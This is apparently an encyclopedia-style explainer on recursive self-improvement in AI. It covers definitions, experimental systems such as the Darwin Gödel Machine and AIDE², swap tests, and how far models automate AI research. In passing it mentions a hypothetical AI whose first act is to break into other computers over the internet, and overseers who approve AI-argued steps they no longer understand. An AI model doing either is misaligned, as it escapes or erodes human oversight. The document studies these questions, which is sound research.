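# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it requires and what could stop it short of superintelligence

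## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better AI system, which is then better at producing the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades it remained almost entirely theoretical because few programs could contribute anything to AI research. Developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for later models. People who study the subject disagree about how much of this work machines must do before the term applies. They also disagree about whether the process might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field, or might stop well below that level.

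### From Good's argument to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good's argument implicitly requires the designing to repeat. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including designing AI.

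The argument gives no reason to think that the third machine would beat the second by as much as the second beat the first, and it does not address how long each round takes. It also starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so it does not cover one that is good at only part of the job.

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularized the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), proposed a "seed AI", a possibly modest starting system that can begin a series of improvements to itself. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Yudkowsky was concerned with growth in the system's capacity to improve rather than better performance at some task. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving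 that the rewrite helps. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later sorted self-changing programs into levels. Some, such as certain computer viruses, alter their own code without getting better at anything. Weak RSI raises performance within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

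Early accounts often pictured a single program improving itself. In an example from the Alignment Forum's entry *intelligence explosion*, the AI's first act of recursive self-improvement is to get into other computers over the internet, which gives it more power to search for ideas. The loop that concerns researchers in 2026 runs through a whole company, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire AI research and development system. The "self" in the name therefore seems odd, since the system doing the improving and the system it produces may be different models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reads the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself. On that reading, "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well.

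### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Nearly all are large language models, which are neural networks whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Work on a new one begins with research ideas, such as a different arrangement of the network, a new mix of training data or a change to the training algorithm. Researchers test these ideas in small training runs that cost a tiny fraction of the full one, and keep the ideas that still seem to help as model size increases.

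Pretraining comes next. In this long and expensive run, the network's weights are adjusted to predict how each text continues in a huge collection of books, web pages and source code. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits that technique with several recent gains in those two fields.

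A trained model by itself only turns input into output. To make it an agent, developers add a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model choose an action, see the result and continue until a task is done. In the last step, staff measure what the system can do, test it for dangerous behavior and decide whether to release it. By then, the developer's own researchers have often been using it for weeks.

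An agent can act at every point in this chain, because nearly all of the work happens on computers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the two main jobs at AI laboratories. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments for training. Agents have taken on more of the engineers' work than the scientists'. One company employee told the workshop behind the report that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. As for the scientists' work, the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November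 30, 2026, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Today's models can also contribute to the training of later ones without anyone planning it. Programmers use them to write code and put it in public repositories, which AI developers draw on for pretraining data. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites 7.38 billion code submissions on the hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier. People still direct, test and select much of that material, so the figure measures how much could be used for training, not how much any future model will learn from it.

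### Where people draw the line

Self-improvement is the broadest of the terms. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses it for any case in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs. An evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained reward model or a person, defines what counts as better. If the definition includes successors, it covers a great deal of ordinary practice. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is narrower, since each gain must also raise the capacity to make the next one. In full RSI, AI designs, builds and tests its successors without human work.

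Some of the most prominent users of the term in 2026 reserve it for that last, strong form. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses RSI to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and the company says it is not there yet. AISI calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" and applies RSI to the point at which the process needs no human intervention. Press usage is similar. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) explains RSI to Axios readers as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance.

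Ord uses the term very broadly, to include loops where people do almost all of the work, systems that edit their own files, systems that build an entirely new model, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. RSI is under way at every leading laboratory by his definition, but has happened nowhere by Anthropic's. The facts are the same under both definitions, but a reader who hears only that RSI "has not been achieved" could easily conclude, mistakenly, that no feedback exists.

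*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that ran into this problem at an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group set out to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense, and quickly found that it had to settle what RSI was. Even "without human work" is a matter of degree. People might still do some of the steps, which Conitzer says already seems to be the situation, or they might only supply more hardware or approve each proposal. They might go on approving steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that the steps were safe.

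The strong definition depends on how much people still do, while Yudkowsky's older notion depends on whether a gain feeds back into the ability to make further gains. A process can meet one definition without meeting the other. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the loop can be largely closed even when people play a substantial part in it, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. The broad sense of RSI is more useful for asking whether progress compounds, with "full RSI" reserved for the strong form.

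RSI is a mechanism, and an intelligence explosion is one course it might take, in which each improvement builds on the last and capability rises extremely fast. Superintelligence is a level of ability. RSI could speed up research by some fixed multiple and go no further, and people could in principle reach superintelligence through slow, ordinary research without an explosion. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, the participants with strong views fell into two camps, according to Toner and colleagues. One camp expected rapid progress to high automation and very advanced capabilities, and the other expected a slower climb that levels off much earlier. Even Anthropic, which uses a demanding definition of RSI, wrote in a passage quoted by Conitzer that achieving recursive improvement would not by itself imply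 an immediate change in industrial production.

### Two questions and four cases

Because the vocabulary is so loose, Chen and colleagues classify systems by what improves and who validates the change. The improvement may be to the system's outputs, its weights, its harness, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process that produces new systems. In the first of three validation groups, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, called a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the second group. Closed loops are rare for every kind of improvement, and Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential one to be a system that rewrites its own standard of "better" without human review.

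Four simple cases show what the classification captures.

| Case | What improves | Who validates the change |
|---|---|---|
| A model revises its draft | Outputs | The model itself, or the reader |
| An agent edits its own harness | Harness | Usually a test suite, with people auditing |
| An AI-designed routine speeds up training | Research process | Correctness checks and a timer, then engineers |
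| A model trains a successor | Weights | Benchmarks, then the people who decide on release |

A case is recursive if the improved system is better at making the next improvement, which neither column settles. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. If the robot practices and drops fewer things, its capability has improved. If it also identifies that it lacks experience of objects slipping, changes how it chooses its practice, and keeps using the new method in later training, it has changed the process that produces capability.

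A model that revises its own draft is not recursively improving itself. The essay gets better, but the same model starts the next one. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that saving the improved document doesn't change this, because the revision has to alter something reusable, such as the weights or the harness. It would be a different case if a developer later trained the model on its best revisions, since that would change the weights.

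An edited harness does persist, but whether the improvement is recursive depends on the edit. A coding agent that gives itself a tool for reading spreadsheets can do more, but it is no better at editing harnesses. If it instead improves the way it searches and tests code, including its own, its next edit should go better. Most existing systems of this kind also keep a fixed outer program that decides which edits survive, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes these systems as precursors to RSI, not complete instances of it. That seems a little strict, since a better agent may still propose better changes under fixed rules, but the outer program itself does not improve.

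In the third case, a hypothetical agent writes a kernel (a low-level routine that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a chip) that makes training ten percent cheaper. If the developer keeps the saving, the same agent will look for the next speedup with the same skill, so the gain is not recursive. If the developer spends the saving on training a stronger model, and that model finds the next speedup with less effort, the improvement has become recursive. Ord counts an AI-designed matrix multiplication algorithm among the early, minor examples of AI partially automating its own development, though it would fall far short of the strong definition.

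In the last case, AI does build AI. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a commercial model to train the largest language model it could from scratch with the resources it had. It did so after a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. The small model was still far weaker than its maker, and nobody would expect it to build a model of its own. In the 1940s, John von Neumann thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. Now suppose the successor were as good as its maker, or better at conversation and law, but no better at AI research. Anthropic's wording, read literally, would still cover the maker. There would be no recursion, though, because the next successor would take just as much work to build as the last.

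### The decisive test

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a system as having positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build can make a similar-sized improvement with less work than the system needed, or a bigger improvement with the same resources and information about the task. RSI requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to build the next.

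Faster progress alone doesn't show that self-improvement is recursive. Developers can add staff, chips and money, and Sunehag notes that progress may then speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work. Whether a loop counts as recursive may also depend on whether one measures human work or machine computation. As agents take over coding and experiments, each improvement can take fewer human hours but more computation, so the loop looks recursive when measured in hours but not when measured in computation.

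Progress can slow even while a system is getting better at improving itself, because its predecessors have already made the easy gains. Comparing this year's improvement with last year's therefore mixes the system's skill at making improvements with the difficulty of those that remain. Liu and colleagues describe a way to separate the two. They use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Experimenters give the old and revised improvers the same starting system and the same budget, and see which produces the larger gain.

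Very few groups have compared a revised improver with the original, and the results that Liu and colleagues collect are mixed. MetaRSI-v1 revises its own policies for updating data, harness and model. Its revised improver added 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 for the unrevised one, and after five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The budgets matched, but the resources used to revise the improver were counted separately. In the other comparison, a research agent discovered by AIDE² replaced the original improver. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart. Even in the MetaRSI-v1 experiment, the gain per round shrank with both improvers. Either further improvements were getting harder to find faster than the revised improver was getting better at finding them, or scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum.

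## Systems that already rewrite their own code, training data and tools

MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE² are two of many systems that run nearly the same algorithm but rewrite different things. Some rewrite an agent's harness. Others rewrite the low-level code that training runs on, the training recipe, or the training data.

### Propose, test, select

The algorithm needs a working starting version, a way to score versions, and a budget. One round goes like this:

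1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, which at first holds only the starting one.
2. A language model reads the parent's code, often with logs of its failures, and writes a change.
3. The program runs the changed version on a set of tasks, usually in a sandbox that cuts it off from the rest of the computer.
4. An evaluator scores the results.
5. A rule keeps the new version or discards it, and the next round starts from the updated archive.

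The simplest archive holds one version, the best so far. This uses few resources, but it discards any change that helps only in combination with a later one, because that change looks harmful on its own. Larger archives keep some weaker versions as possible starting points.

Scores are noisy because a language model behaves a little differently on every run, so a version can beat its parent by luck. A loop that always keeps the highest score will collect lucky versions. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated what happens when a loop tests 99 proposals, none of them any better than the starting version, and each score carries independent random error. On average, the loop still accepts 4.2 proposals, and its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Errors in real loops are often correlated, which can lower the number accepted,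 so 4.2 is only a reference point. The remedy is to test the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing it.

### Proof or experiment

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this problem in theory. While doing its ordinary work, it searches for proofs about its own code, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and the utility it should maximize. It may make any rewrite that provably yields higher expected utility than not making it (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). Not making the rewrite includes the option of searching longer for a better one, so the proof also rules out short-sighted changes.

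Nobody has made the idea practical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, illustrate the difficulty with a coding agent that might gain a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool suited to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Proving in advance that the tool will help is unrealistic, but testing it is fairly easy.

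The newer systems therefore use a benchmark instead of a proof. Without the proof, an accepted change may be harmful, and the search may settle on a version that no small edit improves, even though much better versions exist.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a bare coding agent, a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) with tools for running shell commands and editing files. In each round, a parent agent examines logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into its own code to produce a child. The child enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Each child first attempts ten tasks, and only promising ones go on to larger sets. The DGM can choose any agent in the archive as a parent, but it favors those that score well and have few working offspring.

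After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The loop had never used most of those exercises. The changes it discovered let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

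Much of the improvement carried over to a different benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

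The main test of whether self-improvement mattered compared the full DGM with a run in which the starting agent made all the edits. Scores in that run rose early and then tapered off, while the full DGM continued to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took this as evidence that self-improvement accounted for some of the gains. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzed the runs and found that the gain from an edit did not grow with the quality of the agent that made it, and that the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

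The two setups differed in how often an edit left a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. The success rate for self-editing rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the starting agent's rate fell from 42% to 23%, apparently because it struggled with code that looked less and less like its own.

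So later agents were better improvers in the modest sense that they broke themselves less often. They may have been better in other ways too. A strong agent has less room for improvement, so matching a weak agent's gain might have taken more skill. The agents being edited also differed between the two runs, which makes it hard to separate an editor's skill from the difficulty of improving the agent it edited.

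### AIDE² and its eight-day run

The DGM assumes that an agent that is better at fixing software is also better at rewriting itself. AIDE² relies less on that assumption because it improves a research agent and scores it on AI research tasks. Its developer, Weco AI, first reported the result on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Srikanth and colleagues published the full paper in September.

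The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a metric and a fixed sum of money, and tries to improve the code until the money runs out. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The inner agent gets public scores, while the outer loop uses private scores to decide which rewrites to keep. Every version of the inner agent has the same budget, so a gain should reflect a better method rather than more computation. The inner loop uses Gemini 3 Flash and the outer loop uses Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's weights change.

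The inner loop began with AIDE₀, a deliberately simple agent. Throughout the eight-day main run, the outer loop used AIDE-human, the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Each accepted version became the code that AIDE-human edited next, but none replaced AIDE-human as the editor, which matters for the decisive test.

The outer agent made 99 proposals without human help, and the loop accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing AIDE-human's 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The three runs average 4.3 accepted rewrites, almost exactly what Chen, Zhu and Zheng's useless loop would accept, so the number accepted is no evidence of progress. Under the same assumptions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 could produce the whole rise in the grade. Srikanth and colleagues averaged several runs per task to reduce the noise,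 but the case for a real improvement depends on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the start | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| AIDE₄₇, from step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| AIDE₈₅, the final version | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
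| AIDE-human | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

These gains are too large and consistent to be luck. Some of the improvement over AIDE₀ may only restore what Weco had removed, so AIDE-human is the fairer comparison. The final version clearly beats AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, roughly matches it on FML-Bench and is slightly ahead on MLE-Bench. The lead in weather forecasting is large, but it comes from one task and three runs. Most of the progress came by step 47. The remaining 52 proposals further improved results on ALE-Bench but added almost nothing elsewhere.

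The final agent's most important changes were to its search and its memory. AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five drafting strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks, leaving money for more attempts. A new rule for avoiding lucky scores did not change which solution the agent picked in any held-out run.

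A better harness also seems to matter less when the model is strong. With Claude Fable 5 and a larger budget, AIDE₈₅ scored within one standard error of AIDE₀ on MLE-Bench. But the harness still mattered a lot on ALE-Bench, where the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE₈₅ and Fable 5 scored 1796 in AIDE₀. Part of that gap may come from a defect in AIDE₀, since 48 of its runs at the larger budget stopped early when their prompts exceeded the model's context window.

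### Faster kernels and better training recipes

Google DeepMind has used its models to rewrite code that they run on. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe a system in which an engineer supplies a program and a scoring function, and Gemini models propose edits. A database of earlier programs provides examples for the next prompt. One target was the rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit a chip's memory. The system searched for a better rule using half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use, and the researchers tested the result on the other half.

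The new rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and it reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernels probably accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

Google could put the 1% saving toward a better Gemini, but it would make little difference. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that feedback would take months to reach the next AlphaEvolve. They also tested one small change to the improver, which lets the model revise some of the instructions in its own prompts. Results on two mathematical problems got worse when they turned this off. This shows that an adjustable improver has some value, but it doesn't show that a model trained with the faster kernels finds better kernels.

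Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the training script for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. The system keeps only one version of the script at a time. After about two days and roughly 700 attempted changes, Karpathy reported about 20 that helped. Those changes also improved a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The test on the deeper model is important because, in 700 comparisons on the same small setup, quite a few changes would appear to help by chance.

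The agent improved the recipe for a small model but did not get better at research itself. It ran on a stronger commercial model, which stayed the same and which the small model would never replace. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe a related pattern they call "scientific amnesia", in which results improve from one research campaign to the next but no knowledge of method builds up.

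### A model that writes its own training data

Changing a model's weights is potentially more powerful than changing its harness, because the weights hold the model's own abilities. In the best-known early examples, neural networks trained through self-play reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by 2017. But as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents*, the learning algorithm was designed by humans and stayed fixed. The programs became far better at playing without getting better at designing ways to learn.

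*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method that gives a language model some control over how it learns. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes notes about it, trains on the notes, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the model learns to write more useful notes, using the ones that led to better answers as examples.

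The main experiment used passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and a model with seven billion weights. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without training on a passage, and only 33.5% after training on the raw passage. Adding notes the model wrote before the outer loop began raised its score to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, its notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

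SEAL passes part of the decisive test by design, because its outer loop rewards notes that help the model learn. The model did get better at updating itself, but further rounds brought diminishing returns, apparently because it had settled on one style of note that was easy to learn from. It also forgot some earlier passages as it absorbed new ones, and repeatedly training a model on its own output can degrade it in other ways. The method also needs questions with known answers to tell good notes from bad.

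### Evidence on whether improvers improve

Even a held-out score cannot show that an improver has become better, because the system it works on changes at the same time. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver will raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, though they are equally skilled. The comparison that Liu and colleagues describe, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, avoids this problem by giving both improvers the same starting system and budget.

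One review covered 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 64 of them posted between September 1 and mid-October 2026. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran the swap test, which compares a later improver with an earlier one, on matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, including MetaRSI-v1. Results were mixed for the fourth, STOP, a 2024 system that applies a code-improving program to its own source. Another three studies ran the test without stating that budgets were equal, and the later improver did better in all three.

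This is some evidence that systems that make improvements can themselves improve, but it comes from only seven experiments, and researchers may be less inclined to publish failures. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran their whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

More often, researchers switch off the improver's evolution and measure how much the final score drops. This shows whether letting the improver change helped over the whole run, and the effect can be small. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the original agent as the only editor lowered the SWE-bench score by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. In one of the GPT lineages, the fixed editor did slightly better. *FreeEvolve* (2026) reports a larger benefit of 6.9 points from an improvement skill that the system had evolved and the researchers then froze.

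Srikanth and colleagues report that in the AIDE² comparison that ended level, the new improver, AIDE₄₇, reached its final range after about 20 steps, while the original, AIDE-human, took about 40. If that difference is real, the new improver is faster but has the same ceiling. The researchers had too few runs to tell and judged a conclusive test prohibitively expensive. Weco wrote in its July report, as quoted by Noqta, that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

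The clearest positive result comes from hyperagents, an extension of the DGM. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both of them. The meta agent's ability to rewrite itself matters outside programming, where getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't make an agent better at editing code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the meta agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

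The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. So did agents from earlier DGM runs, even though people had adapted the DGM to the first two jobs. The evolved hyperagents gained 0.630 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with expert grades. In a proper swap test, the researchers moved only the evolved meta agent and kept the original task agent. The gain was 0.620, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agents had, among other things, built themselves a record of which versions did well and a memory for plans and lessons.

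The size of the gain is somewhat misleading. The starting grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so its score is a poor measure of how well the underlying model could grade. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a simple repair that the original meta agent usually failed to find. A longer experiment, in which hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, supports this cautious reading. Those with the inherited improver had an early advantage, but they reached 0.640 compared with 0.610 for those starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

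Other loops have leveled off or gone backward much sooner. In one run of *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) on the survival game Crafter, the harness performed best after four rounds and got worse after a fifth. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found no physical study that isolates a gain from recursion, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether such gains level off in robots.

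Fixed components may explain some of these plateaus. The DGM, AIDE² and hyperagents all edit the software around a frozen model, so they can find better ways to use the model's abilities but cannot make it more capable. The main hyperagent experiments also kept the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents fixed. A loop that included training a new model could remove the limit set by the frozen model, but each round would cost far more.

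## Which parts of AI research AI can now do

People chose the task, the scoring method and the budget before any of the loops in the last section began. Work inside the leading AI companies is divided similarly. Agents write most of the code and look after many of the experiments, while people choose the questions and decide which results matter. Designing and interpreting experiments falls between the two, and the best models have started to match experts at it on small problems with a clear score.

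### Choosing a question

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. Other laboratories seem similar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks of agents inside four frontier laboratories and found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in Kanke, *rTaste*, 2026).

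Companies might keep these decisions from agents out of caution, so their practice alone doesn't show what agents could do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research literature that stopped at 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers later used. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The proposals with no counterpart among the human papers got the worst ratings, so the mismatch was probably not due to the models spotting opportunities that researchers had missed.

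*TASTE*, a 2026 test by Baig and colleagues, measures whether models judge research ideas as experts do. According to Kanke, the models reproduced the experts' preferences little better than chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE is limited because it compares models with experts' preferences, not with the results of carrying out the ideas, and the two can differ. In earlier work that Kanke cites, experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas.

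In Kanke's own study, six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five cheap experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three models audited the results. Of 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

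An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would. But Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had listed first. The auditors were also models and the sample was only seven papers, so these results are far from conclusive. Agents can apparently propose many worthwhile experiments, but their rankings have shown little measurable benefit.

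### Designing an experiment

Models do much better once someone has defined the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight unpublished AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and sends back a report. The model then proposes another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

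The main score is a compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03.

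Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. So models are reaching a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final result, ignoring chip time, has not accelerated and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

Progress on these tasks is also unusually easy to measure. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise, whereas researchers at a frontier laboratory usually have to build their own imperfect measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

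Neither the models nor the experts invented a new structural component. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify the models' 540 final submissions, and none contained one that was absent from the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments, all from the most successful runs, also found none. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a component. On problems of this size, people and models both succeed by recombining what is already known, so the test cannot show whether models would fall behind where invention is necessary.

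Agents have also designed every experiment in a research project after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

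### Writing and running the code

Agents have taken over coding more than any other step of AI research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

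Running experiments involves a lot of debugging, and agents are good at it. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging flag was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours where teams help researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

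Performance is uneven even within software. On November 18, OpenAI published a second set of measurements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

People therefore still intervene often, especially on longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Engineers also review code, although Claude now reads every proposed change at Anthropic first. This automated review is useful and takes little human time, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

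### Interpreting results and deciding what to do next

Experts in TasteVal were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling whether a result came from a better idea or a lucky run. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time.

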